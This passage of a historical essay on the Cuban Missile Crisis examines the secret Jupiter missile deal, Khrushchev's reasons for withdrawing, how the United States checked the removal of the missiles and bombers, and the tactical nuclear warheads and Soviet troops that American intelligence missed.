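The State Department drafted a reply refusing any trade over Turkey. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen wrote another in 45 minutes that accepted the terms of the first letter, and the president revised and signed it. In his memoir, Robert Kennedy presents the idea of accepting those terms as his own. The History News Network notes that other participants and scholars credited Thompson, Bundy or Martin, and that Rusk believed Thompson had suggested it first.

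Kennedy's reply mentioned Khrushchev's second letter, though people often remember it as ignoring the letter. Kennedy said that, once the Cuban problem was settled, he would be willing to discuss wider arms questions with his allies. He dealt with the specific demand about Turkey through his brother.

| Promise | Conditions | How the two sides made it |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would remove its offensive weapons from Cuba and send no more | UN observation and supervision, with work on the sites stopping first | Kennedy's letter of 27 October, which Khrushchev accepted the next day |
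| The United States would lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion of Cuba | UN arrangements to make sure that the Soviet promises were kept | The same letters |
| The United States would remove its Jupiters from Turkey | The Soviets had to dismantle the sites in Cuba first and keep the promise secret | Robert Kennedy's conversation with Dobrynin |

Kennedy expected other countries in the Western Hemisphere to join him in assuring Cuba that they would not invade, but his own pledge depended on the United Nations first putting adequate arrangements in place. From 28 October, Castro objected to inspection, which put those arrangements in doubt.

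Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin alone at the Justice Department at 7:45 p.m. on 27 October. In his own account, he told the ambassador that reconnaissance flights would continue and that American planes would shoot back if fired on. He wanted a commitment by the next day that the Soviets would remove the missile bases. If they did not, "we would remove them". He said this was a statement of fact, not an ultimatum.

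*Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) likewise puts the danger from the flights first. Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy said the military were demanding that the president arm the reconnaissance planes and "respond to fire with fire". When Dobrynin asked what right the planes had to be over Cuba, Kennedy cited the OAS resolution.

Robert Kennedy's and Dobrynin's accounts differ over Turkey. In his memoir, Kennedy says he told Dobrynin that there could be no quid pro quo and that NATO would have to make the decision. He then added that his brother had long wanted the Jupiters out and that they would be gone shortly after the crisis. Dobrynin understood this as an American commitment to remove them if the Soviets dismantled the sites in Cuba.

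Later events support Dobrynin's account. Khrushchev wrote to the president setting out the arrangement, and on 30 October Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962) reports that Kennedy confirmed an "understanding" on the Turkish bases but would not put it in writing or let anyone connect it with Cuba. According to Dobrynin's cable, quoted by Blanton, Kennedy said the letter might one day surface and do "irreparable harm to my political career".

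### The decision of 28 October

Khrushchev opened the Presidium meeting of 28 October by saying that Soviet forces had orders to retaliate if attacked, and that "we agree to dismantle the missile installations", according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 63* (1962). He then dictated his letter to Kennedy. Malin did not record why Khrushchev had stopped insisting on the removal of the Jupiter missiles.

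Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy appears only later in Malin's notes, under a continuation of the meeting. This suggests that Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles before the Presidium discussed either the warning or the promise about Turkey. But Malin's numbered items are not in order, and Khrushchev could have learned of the cable before his colleagues discussed it. The notes therefore give good reason to doubt that Robert Kennedy's message decided the matter, but do not rule it out.

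The effect of Castro's message on the decision is just as uncertain. On 26 October he wrote to Khrushchev urging him, as Temple University summarises it, to attack the United States if the Americans invaded Cuba. Khrushchev had reason to be alarmed by an ally who wanted him to start a nuclear war on Cuba's behalf. By December he was calling the Cubans "unreliable allies", partly because of this letter, according to the archive's introduction to *Telegram from Nikita Khrushchev to Anastas Mikoyan* (1962). But Malin's notes of 28 October record only that Khrushchev dictated a letter to Castro, and contain no discussion of Castro's proposal.

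Khrushchev explained his decision two days later to Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak Communist leader. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) quotes him as saying "this time we really were on the verge of war" and that he had needed to act very quickly because the United States was threatening to invade.

### Which explanation fits best?

Fear of an imminent American attack explains the timing of the final decision better than anything else. In a speech on 12 December, quoted by George, Khrushchev repeated that Cuban and other sources had warned him on the morning of 27 October of an attack within two or three days. But he told the Presidium that same day that he did not expect one. He may have received the warnings and disbelieved them until the Americans lost a U-2 that day. He also had a motive to exaggerate, since he was defending a retreat to people who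 might otherwise have blamed him for it. Fear of an imminent attack also does not explain why he was already considering withdrawal on 25 October.

American military superiority better explains that earlier willingness. Khrushchev's conventional forces could not have broken the quarantine or defended Cuba against a full invasion, and he told the Presidium that fighting was not to his benefit. After the crisis, as George observes, people who wanted more nuclear weapons credited America's nuclear advantage, while people who wanted larger conventional forces credited the build-up in the Caribbean. The Presidium notes do not settle this argument. Khrushchev talked about both sides firing, which would have been frightening even if the United States had no numerical advantage. Superiority also cannot explain why he demanded more one day and gave in the next, because the balance of forces had barely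 changed.

The concessions mattered too, especially the pledge not to invade. Khrushchev asked for it before Kennedy offered it, and it let him claim that the missiles had achieved their purpose of protecting Cuba. There is weaker evidence that Kennedy's secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey influenced him. He had been prepared to settle without it on 25 October, and he may have decided to do so again on 28 October before he knew of it. But without pressure, Kennedy would probably have had to concede more, since Khrushchev asked for more when he thought the danger of attack had eased.

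Blanton concludes that both leaders backed away because they felt events were slipping out of their control. Khrushchev's image of the tightening knot supports this, and so perhaps does Castro's letter. But this fear is hard to separate from the fear of an attack, since the main danger of an unauthorised shot was that it might provoke one. Khrushchev also did not sound shaken by the loss of the U-2 when he spoke to Novotný on 30 October. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962) records him saying simply that "we have shot down one U-2 aircraft with our missiles".

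The most plausible account combines these explanations. Within three days of Kennedy's speech, the risk of war had made Khrushchev willing to give up the missiles, and the no-invasion pledge gave him acceptable terms. Something he learned on 27 or 28 October then persuaded him to stop bargaining, perhaps the U-2, Castro's letter, Robert Kennedy's warning or the arrival of Kennedy's written offer.

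The quarantine kept more missiles from reaching Cuba and gave Khrushchev several days to reconsider before anyone had attacked. He disliked it enough to ask Kennedy to lift it, but the quarantine did not stop work on the R-12 sites and gave him little reason to hurry. The possibility of an attack did more to make him settle quickly.

### George's argument about the ultimatum

George argues that the blockade alone was too weak to remove the missiles, and that Kennedy succeeded only after changing his strategy. He distinguishes two forms of coercive diplomacy. In the "try-and-see" approach, a leader makes a demand, applies some pressure and waits for the opponent's response before deciding what to do next. An ultimatum adds a time limit and a credible threat of punishment if the opponent refuses.

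At sea, the blockade worked rather like an ultimatum. Each Soviet ship would reach the blockade line at a certain time and then have to stop or force its way through, so Kennedy did not have to set a deadline. Nothing similar forced Khrushchev to decide about the missiles already in Cuba.

Kennedy's speech of 22 October set no deadline for removing the missiles. He hinted at further action but told Americans to expect "many months of sacrifice and self-discipline". On the same day, he cut an explicit threat of a strike from the speech that Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, was about to give there.

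George thinks this caution was partly a bargaining tactic. Kennedy expected to make concessions to get the missiles removed, but he wanted to convince Khrushchev of his determination first so that the concessions could be smaller. Robert Kennedy told the president's aide Arthur Schlesinger that they would have to make a deal, but that concessions should come at the end. For the same reason, the president turned down U Thant's proposal of 24 October, which would have suspended the quarantine in return for a halt in arms shipments while leaving the missiles in Cuba.

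Even on 26 October, Kennedy was increasing the pressure gradually. He increased low-level flights from two a day to one every two hours and had officials prepare to ban fuel shipments. When a State Department spokesman drew reporters' attention to the threat of further action, Kennedy rebuked him.

The next day President Kennedy gave Khrushchev what George calls a "tacit ultimatum". Robert Kennedy supplied the missing deadline and threat, together with the promise about the Jupiters. According to George, the president changed his approach because the missiles were close to full readiness and because, after the loss of the U-2, he feared that another incident would force him to retaliate. He had avoided an ultimatum because it might start a war, but now he needed a quick settlement to prevent one.

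The Presidium notes support part of this argument. On 27 October Khrushchev used the time he had to ask for more, which shows the weakness of pressure without a deadline. But George underestimated what the first three days had achieved. Khrushchev had already outlined most of the final settlement on 25 October, while Kennedy was still following the "try-and-see" approach. And if Khrushchev made his final decision before he knew what Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin, the ultimatum could not have caused it.

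George also thinks Khrushchev missed a better option. He could have stopped work on the sites without dismantling them, waited for the pressure on Kennedy to ease, and then bargained for the removal of the Jupiters with the support of other governments at the United Nations. Khrushchev mentioned earlier instructions to stop work in his letter of 28 October, but George found no sign that he had told Kennedy about them before then.

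### Was Kennedy lucky?

Dean Acheson, who had argued for an airstrike, thought Kennedy had been "phenomenally lucky" to get the missiles out without one. In his view, Khrushchev needlessly "went to pieces" when a military confrontation seemed inevitable. Acheson had read *Thirteen Days* and was not convinced that the United States would have attacked if Khrushchev had stayed calm.

George replies that Acheson ignored the ultimatum and the risk Khrushchev would have run by rejecting it. Kennedy had made the threat believable by enforcing the blockade and assembling an invasion force. Khrushchev also received something worthwhile in return, so his decision was not simply a loss of nerve. George accepts that Kennedy had some luck, but concludes that by the evening of 27 October he "had earned the remaining luck he needed".

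George is more persuasive about Khrushchev than about Kennedy. On 25 October Khrushchev set out a reasoned trade, and three days later he accepted slightly better terms. Although he also told the Presidium that "we began and got cold feet", his colleagues discussed the offer as a sensible tactic, and nobody in the notes seems to be panicking.

Acheson was probably right that an attack was not inevitable, and George doubted that Kennedy would have ordered one immediately. McNamara later said that he would have recommended banning fuel before an airstrike. Sorensen also did not think the president would have attacked at once, but he expected the pressure to attack to become very strong by Tuesday, 30 October. Robert Kennedy wrote that he and his brother expected a military confrontation by that day. On Sunday morning he was at a horse show with his daughters when Rusk telephoned to say that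 Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles.

Kennedy had prepared another concession, according to a letter from Rusk that Bundy read out at a conference in 1987. Rusk wrote that on the evening of 27 October the president had asked him to contact Andrew Cordier, a former UN official at Columbia University. Cordier was to be ready to have U Thant publicly propose trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, which Kennedy could then accept. The story rests on Rusk's memory 25 years later, because only he and Kennedy knew of the plan. If it is accurate, Khrushchev might have won a public trade for the Jupiters by holding out a little longer.

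### How secrecy changed the lessons

Keeping the promise about Turkey secret probably made it easier for Kennedy to give. He did not have to explain to NATO why he had traded away an ally's missiles under Soviet pressure, or to voters why he had rewarded Khrushchev for deceiving him. But the secrecy also made his success seem to depend on threats much more than it did.

Kennedy's officials kept the deal over the Jupiter missiles secret for years. Blanton reports that Rusk denied any deal in cables to American ambassadors, McNamara denied it in testimony to Congress, and Kennedy's aides blamed Stevenson for even suggesting a trade. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his assassination, disclosed that the Jupiters would leave Turkey but denied that this was part of a bargain. When Dobrynin challenged him at a conference in Moscow in 1989, Sorensen admitted that he had cut a "very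 explicit" reference to the deal from the manuscript. Dobrynin's cable about his meeting with Robert Kennedy became public only in 1994.

In his introduction to the memoir, the former British prime minister Harold Macmillan praised Kennedy for refusing "to bargain the security of the Western world" by accepting a face-saving Soviet offer at the expense of America's allies. Macmillan either did not know what Robert Kennedy had promised Dobrynin or was helping to conceal it.

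Some readers did notice that Kennedy had made a concession. In 1971, George used the memoir's edited account to argue that the concession was genuine, and he criticised theories of coercion that relied on threats alone. But he could not know how explicit the promise was, or that Kennedy had a public trade ready as a fallback.

Blanton thinks American policymakers repeatedly misused the crisis as a precedent, from the "calibrated" escalation in Vietnam to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Secrecy about the settlement contributed to this by hiding the evidence that would most clearly have warned them against relying on threats alone, though officials could also draw poor comparisons from accurate history. According to Blanton, hardliners in Hanoi saw Khrushchev's retreat as Soviet weakness and decided to step up the war in South Vietnam.

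## How was the withdrawal checked, and when did the pressure end?

The United States used aircraft and ships to check the withdrawal because Castro would not let inspectors into Cuba. By 11 November the Navy had counted 42 missiles leaving, the number the Soviet government had declared. Kennedy kept the quarantine until 20 November, when Khrushchev promised to remove the Il-28 bombers too. American intelligence had not detected the 98 tactical nuclear warheads still in Cuba that day.

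### Castro's refusal

U Thant flew to Havana to arrange the United Nations supervision that Kennedy had required. On 30 October Kennedy agreed to suspend reconnaissance flights and active quarantine operations while U Thant tried to arrange this. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, U Thant returned with assurances that the missiles would leave within days, but without any right to inspect.

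Cuba also turned down the alternatives, which Kennedy listed in a message to Khrushchev on 15 November, printed in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*. The Cubans had refused Red Cross inspection at their ports and two proposals to use ambassadors already in Havana, first from Latin America and then from non-aligned countries. Soviet negotiators said they had no objection to inspection themselves but needed Cuba's consent.

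By 16 November the Soviets were reporting that Cuba would accept UN observers if the United States did too, but nothing came of the idea. According to the State Department's *Summary Record of the 26th Meeting of the Executive Committee*, Robert Kennedy doubted at that day's ExComm meeting that the administration could persuade the American people to accept an inspection of Florida. He thought inspectors would also have to visit two or three Soviet ports.

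The Americans therefore had to rely on aerial photographs. When flights resumed on 1 November after a two-day pause, they showed that Soviet crews had dismantled, or were dismantling, every known R-12 site and had apparently bulldozed the launch pads. Work on the R-14 sites had stopped. But the missiles had left the sites, and the Americans did not know where they were. Flights during the pause might have photographed the missiles on their way to the ports.

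### Counting missiles at sea

Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, proposed a way to check the withdrawal without Castro's consent. In New York, he told Stevenson and John McCloy, the head of the American negotiating team, that there were 42 missiles in Cuba. He offered to name the ships that would carry them and to let American ships come alongside and count the missiles. The United States accepted on 7 November, when six of the nine ships he named had already sailed.

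The inspections began badly. The Soviet ships did not keep to the agreed route, and Admiral Anderson told his commanders, "Don't wait -- go find them." On 8 November the destroyer *Perry* asked the *Volgoles* to uncover her missiles, and her crew replied, "I cannot show U.S." Two destroyers followed her overnight, and the next morning her crew rolled back the canvas. The master of another ship, the *Komsomol*, would uncover only the nose and tail of one of his eight missiles until he had asked Moscow for instructions, which took about six hours. The last ship, the *Kurchatov*, eluded the Navy until 11 November.

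Each missile was in a watertight seal under its canvas. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Navy not to ask the Soviet crews to break the seals, so the sailors saw and photographed long cylinders without nose cones. They counted 42 on eight ships. The ninth ship carried only people and equipment.

### Did 42 mean all of them?

The Soviet declaration of 42 missiles was accurate, since it matches the number Statsenko reported to his superiors. American sailors probably could not have distinguished his six training missiles from the live ones through the missiles' seals.

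American estimates were higher than the Soviet number. On 30 October the Joint Chiefs still put the number of R-12s in Cuba at 48, two for each launcher, with 24 or possibly 32 R-14s. Kennedy overstated the match when he said at his news conference on 20 November that the Soviet number "closely corresponded to our own information".

He had been more careful in his message to Khrushchev five days earlier. He wrote that he was "reasonably sure" 42 missiles had left, but that nobody had verified that no others remained, and that there were many reports of missiles in caves. Counting departures could not settle this because Washington did not know how many missiles had arrived. It had only the Soviet figure and its own estimate. Coleman (2007), in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*, quotes a recording from 1 November in which Rusk wondered whether the withdrawal might be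 "a gigantic hoax".

The Americans had even less evidence about the missiles' warheads. On 10 November a helicopter carried a neutron detector over one of the ships, the *Bratsk*, and got readings that the Navy considered inconclusive. A second attempt, over the *Bratsk* and the *Polzunov*, found nothing, and the Navy cancelled the remaining attempts.

The US Navy was probably searching the wrong ships. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the R-12 warheads had most likely left on the *Aleksandrovsk*, which was not on Kuznetsov's list. In January 1963 the CIA re-examined its photographs of the ship and found that she had been in her home port on 23 November, with vans for missile nose cones on deck. When Kennedy lifted the quarantine, he had only Soviet assurances that the warheads had gone.

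### The dispute over the bombers

Khrushchev had agreed on 28 October to remove the arms "which you described as offensive". This left the definition to Kennedy, whose quarantine proclamation had listed bombers. But Soviet crews were still assembling Il-28 bombers on 1 November, and Khrushchev argued that the planes were not offensive and that Kennedy was making a new demand. Kennedy answered in *Draft letter from Kennedy to Khrushchev, November 5* that the list had been public when they made their agreement.

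Kennedy's advisers were less firm about the bombers than about the missiles. On 6 November they persuaded him to get the missiles out first, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. Ball suggested accepting that Khrushchev could not control Castro and treating the bombers as a problem between Washington and Havana. Coleman thinks domestic politics led Kennedy to take a slightly harder line in these negotiations than he might have otherwise.

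On 12 November Khrushchev gave his "gentleman's word" that the bombers would leave, but not immediately. Robert Kennedy offered to have the quarantine lifted at once if Khrushchev ordered the bombers out and they left within 30 days. On 14 November Khrushchev replied that he would probably need two or three months. He wanted the Americans to lift the quarantine, stop their flights over Cuba and put both sides' commitments in writing first.

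Kennedy kept the quarantine in place because Khrushchev wanted it lifted and Kennedy could lift it without Castro's cooperation. It had little remaining effect at sea. From 1 November, American crews had orders to challenge ships bound for Cuba but not to board them without the Joint Chiefs' permission. Anderson worried that enforcement was becoming too lax, since 16 Soviet ships and one East German ship were on their way and might have suspicious cargo below decks.

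On 13 November the administration decided that if Khrushchev refused to give up the bombers, the Navy would start boarding ships again, first one from a non-communist country, then one from the Soviet bloc and finally a Soviet one. On 19 November Ball told McCloy to warn the Soviets that without a deal on the bombers they could expect a wider and more drastic quarantine.

Khrushchev agreed the next day to remove the bombers within a month. The threat probably affected the timing more than the decision, because he had already promised to remove them. Kennedy had also eased his terms for lifting the quarantine. On 15 November he told Khrushchev that, although the United States was entitled to insist on safeguards against new missiles as well, he would lift the quarantine if Khrushchev ordered the bombers removed.

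The quarantine therefore ended before the bombers left. Bakaev (1962) reported in *Memorandum from the Head of the USSR Merchant Fleet* that 42 of them sailed on three ships between 4 and 6 December. Crews on two of the ships opened crates for American photographers. An American intelligence brief from early November, hosted by The Black Vault, gave the same total for Il-28s and fuselage crates in Cuba.

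Other military pressure lasted well beyond 28 October. American readiness to invade Cuba peaked on 15 November, according to Coleman. Norris writes that the Strategic Air Command stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November and returned to its normal state on 27 November. The flights over Cuba continued after that, because Kennedy had no other way to check for new missiles.

### What became of the no-invasion pledge?

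Khrushchev never got the formal non-invasion pledge he had asked for. When UN verification failed, Kennedy stopped demanding inspection on the ground but kept the pledge conditional. On 20 November he said there would be "peace in the Caribbean" if all offensive weapons were removed from Cuba and kept out, under adequate verification, and if Cuba did not export aggressive communism.

The next day, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy (1962) wrote that there need be no fear of invasion "while matters take their present favorable course". Privately, he told the ExComm that he wanted to keep the right to invade if civil war broke out in Cuba, if Castro backed guerrillas elsewhere in Latin America, or if offensive weapons returned. Rusk had already noticed that such conditions made the promise sound like preparation for an attack.

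The Soviets wanted a signed protocol. McCloy told the ExComm that he and his colleagues had scared them off the idea by saying it would need congressional approval. After Khrushchev gave way on the bombers, McCloy thought Khrushchev had earned a declaration, but Bundy wanted real verification first. On 29 November Kennedy said he would rather have Soviet troops in Cuba than give Castro a no-invasion pledge.

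On 14 December the Soviets rejected the last American draft because it qualified the pledge too heavily, mentioned the flights and gave Cuba no part in the agreement. The two governments eventually sent U Thant a joint letter admitting that they could not agree.

Khrushchev still got much of what he wanted in practice. President Johnson kept the policy of not invading Cuba, under similar conditions. But the promise did not cover covert action, and in June 1963 Kennedy approved a new CIA plan to weaken Castro's government.

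### The warheads that stayed until December

Moscow at first intended to leave the tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba, since neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had mentioned them in his letters. Soviet troops unloaded some of them from the *Aleksandrovsk* on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, while Khrushchev was preparing to give up the R-12 missiles. Around the first week of November, Malinovsky told General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces on the island, that the warheads would probably remain under his control.

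Khrushchev had sent Mikoyan to Havana to repair relations with Castro, who resented the withdrawal. Mikoyan told the Cubans that they would keep every weapon Khrushchev had not promised to remove. On 8 November he proposed handing over the remaining weapons gradually as Soviet specialists trained Cuban crews, and Moscow approved. Five days later he assured Castro that it would be "practically impossible to find the warheads", even for inspectors on the ground. If he was right, Washington might not have learned much more from the inspections Castro refused.

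Castro was angry that Khrushchev was giving up the bombers as well, and over the following days he ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft. He also told Cuba's representative at the United Nations that "we possess tactical nuclear weapons, which we should keep". This led Mikoyan to change his mind and conclude that Moscow could not control its ally and should not leave nuclear weapons with him.

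In a cable dated 22 November, Mikoyan advised Moscow to withdraw the warheads. He suggested telling Castro that an "unpublished law" forbade the Soviet Union to give nuclear weapons to other countries. According to the National Security Archive, he probably made the law up. The Presidium approved that morning, and in the evening Mikoyan spent more than four hours explaining the decision to the Cubans. Castro argued that the Americans did not know about the weapons and that the Cubans could hide them in caves, but Mikoyan refused to leave them.

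Mikoyan may not have been the only Soviet leader who wanted the warheads out. A telegram from Malinovsky dated 20 November, two days before Mikoyan's cable was logged, orders Pliyev to load them. But it names a different ship from the one that carried them, and the Archive suspects that the date is wrong or that the ministry drafted the order in advance.

Troops began moving the warheads to the port of Mariel on 25 November, and the *Arkhangelsk* sailed with them on the morning of 1 December. It carried 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs for Il-28s. Kennedy did not know about the bombs, but they strengthen his case that the Il-28s were offensive weapons.

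On 15 November Kuznetsov, on instructions, told Stevenson that "all nuclear weapons have been removed from Cuba". It is unclear whether he knew this was false. Bundy reported the statement to the ExComm as new, and Kennedy repeated it to reporters on 20 November as a Soviet assurance. Three days earlier, McCone had warned Kennedy that short-range missiles remained in Cuba, including some that could carry nuclear warheads, but American intelligence had not found any warheads for them.

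The checks covered only the weapons Washington had already discovered, so they confirmed that the missiles and bombers had gone but did not reveal the tactical warheads it had missed.

| Weapons | What Washington knew before the withdrawal | What left Cuba | American check |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-12 missiles | Had photographed the sites and estimated 48 missiles | 42, including 6 for training | Counted all 42 at sea, under their seals |
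| Il-28 bombers | Had counted 42 from photographs | 42 | Photographed the ships and some opened crates |
| Warheads for the R-12s and R-14s | Assumed they might be present but had not found them | 60 | Neutron detector flights over other ships |
| Tactical nuclear warheads | Had not detected them | 98 | None |

Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official during the crisis, later argued that knowing about the tactical warheads would have made a settlement much harder. As Coleman quotes him, it would have been very difficult, if not impossible, to verify that none remained. Kennedy could lift the quarantine on 20 November partly because he did not know there were tactical warheads to check for.

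## What did Washington not know about the weapons and troops in Cuba?

Washington did not know that about 42,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, that nuclear warheads had begun arriving on 4 October, or that 98 of those warheads were for short-range weapons meant to stop an invasion. American planners assumed that the R-12 missiles might have nuclear warheads. By 26 October, Kennedy's advisers also knew of a rocket launcher in Cuba that could fire conventional or nuclear warheads. But American intelligence did not identify any nuclear warheads in Cuba during the crisis.

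| Subject | What American officials believed | What later evidence established |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet personnel | 6,000 to 8,000 (McNamara, 20 October) | 41,902 on 24 October (Norris) |
| R-12 warheads | Possibly present, so planners should allow for them | 36, from 4 October (Norris) |
| Main warhead store | Probably near the port of Mariel | Bejucal, south of Havana (Norris) |
| Luna rockets | No photograph until 25 October, and no proof of nuclear warheads after that | 36 rockets and 12 nuclear warheads (Norris) |
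| Cruise missiles | About 150, all conventional and for coastal defence | Two types, one of them with 80 nuclear warheads (Coleman) |
| Bombs for the Il-28s | None detected | 6 (National Security Archive) |

### How many Soviet troops were in Cuba?

McNamara's figure of 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet troops was barely enough to account for Statsenko's missile division. Norris puts the whole force at 41,902 on the day the quarantine took effect, out of a planned 45,000.

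American estimates of Soviet troop numbers in Cuba were still much too low after the crisis. In February 1963 McCone announced that about 22,000 Soviet troops had been there in September and October. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, Sixty Years Later* (Heitchue, 2022), American intelligence experts were shocked when they learned the real number decades later. They were even more shocked that the troops formed an organised fighting force, with at least 10,000 men trained for combat. The CIA had expected technicians and advisers sent to train Cubans.

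The CIA unit that ran covert operations against Castro may have come closer to the true number of Soviet troops. Samuel Halpern, an officer in the unit, later testified that it had estimated 45,000 to 50,000 in September. He did not know what happened to the estimate. The historians James Blight and David Welch suspect that the analysts who received it saw only what they expected to see. But the unit's figure was too high for September, since even by late October fewer troops than that had arrived.

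By mid-November, American analysts had recognised part of the fighting force from photographs of four camps. On 14 November, after the R-12 missiles had left, a Defense Intelligence Agency estimate described mobile Soviet ground units of reduced regimental size "with a possible nuclear capability", according to the summary in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

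### When did the warheads arrive, and where were they?

The *Indigirka* brought 90 warheads to Mariel on 4 October, after a 19-day voyage from Severomorsk, a naval port in the Soviet Arctic. The *Aleksandrovsk* brought another 68 to La Isabela on 23 October. That made 158, not counting the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines.

| Weapon | *Indigirka* | *Aleksandrovsk* | Yield of each warhead | Range | Intended targets |
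|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-12 missile | 36 | 0 | 1 megaton | 1,020 nautical miles | The United States |
| R-14 missile | 0 | 24 | 1 megaton | 2,200 nautical miles | The United States |
| FKR cruise missile | 36 | 44 | 5 to 14 kilotons | Up to about 110 miles | Guantánamo and ships or troops off the coast |
| Luna rocket | 12 | 0 | 2 kilotons | About 25 miles | Troops coming ashore |
| Il-28 bomb | 6 | 0 | 12 kilotons | 700 miles, the bomber's combat radius | An invasion force |

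The division between the two ships comes from Norris. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, wrote that the *Indigirka* carried all 80 FKR warheads. But Soviet troops unloaded tactical warheads from the *Aleksandrovsk* in late October, so Norris is more likely to be right. The total is better supported, because Malinovsky's telegram of 20 November lists the same numbers of tactical warheads for return to the Soviet Union. The 24 R-14 warheads stayed aboard the *Aleksandrovsk* because their missiles never reached Cuba.

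American analysts never saw a nuclear warhead in Cuba, and in 1964 the CIA still could not say whether any had arrived. They did see possible signs of warheads, including large vans that seemed suitable for handling nose cones at five of the six R-12 sites, arch-roofed bunkers under construction near the sites, and about two dozen sealed containers at a disused naval airfield at Mariel. CIA analysts reasoned that if the *Aleksandrovsk* had carried warheads, those must have been the first to arrive, because nearly all the other ships had come through the Baltic or the Black Sea. They had missed the *Indigirka*, which had delivered warheads 19 days before the *Aleksandrovsk* arrived.

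Norris gives two locations for the 36 R-12 warheads. In his main text they are in vans parked near the missile sites, but in an appendix they are in storage at Bejucal, about 13 miles south of Havana. Statsenko supports the appendix, since the central store he describes was far from all three of his regiments. Michael Dobbs later found vans of the right type at Bejucal in old American reconnaissance film.

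The main text could be right about Sidorov's regiment, near Sagua la Grande, but only after its warheads arrived from the store on the night of 26 October. The other regiments' warheads apparently stayed at Bejucal. Dino Brugioni, a CIA photographic interpreter, presumed that crews at Sagua la Grande had fitted a warhead to a missile by 23 October. He was very probably wrong, because the warheads were still at the other end of the island.

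Gribkov wrote that the nuclear custodians never released any warheads to other commanders during the crisis. His account and Statsenko's may both be true, because the custodians could have moved Sidorov's warheads to his sites and kept control of them there.

American analysts had photographed Bejucal many times and at one point listed it as a possible nuclear store. They dismissed it because it had one rickety fence and an open gate, not the multiple fences and roadblocks that surrounded such stores in the Soviet Union. They also missed a similar bunker at Managua, which held the warheads for the Lunas.

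### The weapons meant for an invasion force

The Soviet plan included nuclear FKRs from the start. The May proposal included 16 launchers with five warheads each. On 6 September Malinovsky suggested adding Lunas, nuclear bombs for the Il-28s and 18 nuclear-armed R-11M missiles, an early type of Scud. The next day, three days after Kennedy's first public warning, Khrushchev approved the Lunas and the bombs but not the R-11Ms.

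The FKR was a cruise missile, which flies like a small pilotless aircraft. Norris gives its range as 50 to 60 miles, which is probably too low, since the Soviet plan gave 111 miles and Coleman gives 90 to 109. Two regiments had eight launchers each. In their order of 8 September, Malinovsky and Zakharov told the western regiment to cover the coast and the eastern one to be ready to strike Guantánamo.

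Around 24 October, a convoy of FKRs from the eastern regiment moved to the village of Vilorio. Two days later it went on to Filipinas, 15 miles from the American base at Guantánamo, where it stayed until 12 November. American naval intelligence noticed the convoy but recorded it as "unidentified artillery equipment". By then the United States had evacuated more than 2,800 family members from the base and reinforced it with 5,000 Marines.

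It is less clear whether the launchers at Filipinas had warheads nearby. Gribkov placed 40 warheads in a store near the eastern regiment. But troops did not begin unloading the *Aleksandrovsk* until the night of 26 October, so if those 40 were among the 44 warheads on the ship, they were still on board when the convoy set out.

The Luna, which NATO called the FROG, was an unguided rocket on a tracked launcher. It was too inaccurate to be much use with conventional explosives, but a two-kiloton warhead made up for that. American analysts estimated that a crew could fire one 15 to 30 minutes after reaching a prepared position. There were six launchers, two with each of three motorised rifle regiments around Artemisa, Havana and Santa Clara. The six nuclear bombs were the least ready of these weapons, because the Il-28s meant to carry them were still in crates near Holguín.

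Malinovsky also wanted to use antiaircraft missiles against an invasion. In his September proposal, Malinovsky (1962) reported that the type of missile defending Cuba had struck within 100 to 120 metres of ground targets 24 kilometres away. He thought it could also hit ships after small changes to its guidance stations.

Soviet planners meant to use the short-range nuclear weapons if the United States invaded. Norris cites a judgment that there is no evidence the weapons were there to deter an invasion, since nobody planned to reveal them. Gribkov explained that General Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, was too far from reinforcements to manage with conventional weapons. Nikolai Beloborodov, who ran the nuclear arsenal, put the conventional balance at ten to one against the Soviet forces. In his memoir *The War was Averted*, quoted by Heitchue, he wrote that tactical nuclear weapons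 were the only way to repel a massive assault.

But Beloborodov also thought that using such weapons "would be the beginning of the end", according to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Crisis Lasted 59 Days, Not Just 13* (2022).

### What did American officials know about them?

By 19 October refugees had reported Lunas in Cuba, but analysts had no photograph to confirm the reports. The Soviets at first parked the rockets in the open and began hiding them when low-level flights started on 23 October. A plane photographed a launcher on 25 October. Kennedy and his advisers heard about it the next day, and on 27 October the CIA noted in its daily summary for the president that the weapon could carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

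Coleman argues that tactical nuclear weapons were a known risk at the height of the crisis. American officials had no proof that warheads were present, he writes, but they explicitly assumed that the Soviets had sent them. He quotes several officials who later remembered it differently. McNamara said that "we never in the world believed he had tactical nuclear weapons", and George Ball wrote in 1992 that nobody on the ExComm knew about the short-range missiles. Ball was wrong, because the recording of 26 October shows that advisers heard about a launcher for these missiles.

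Coleman's evidence is stronger for November and the following months than for October. On 2 November Taylor told Kennedy that the Joint Chiefs had to "accept the possibility" that nuclear weapons would be used against an invasion, but he thought this unlikely and assumed that Cuban leaders would decide whether to use them. The National Security Archive concludes that planners had discounted the danger even after seeing the launcher. McNamara was probably so surprised later because he knew the weapon could carry a nuclear warhead but had not expected any warheads for it to be in Cuba.

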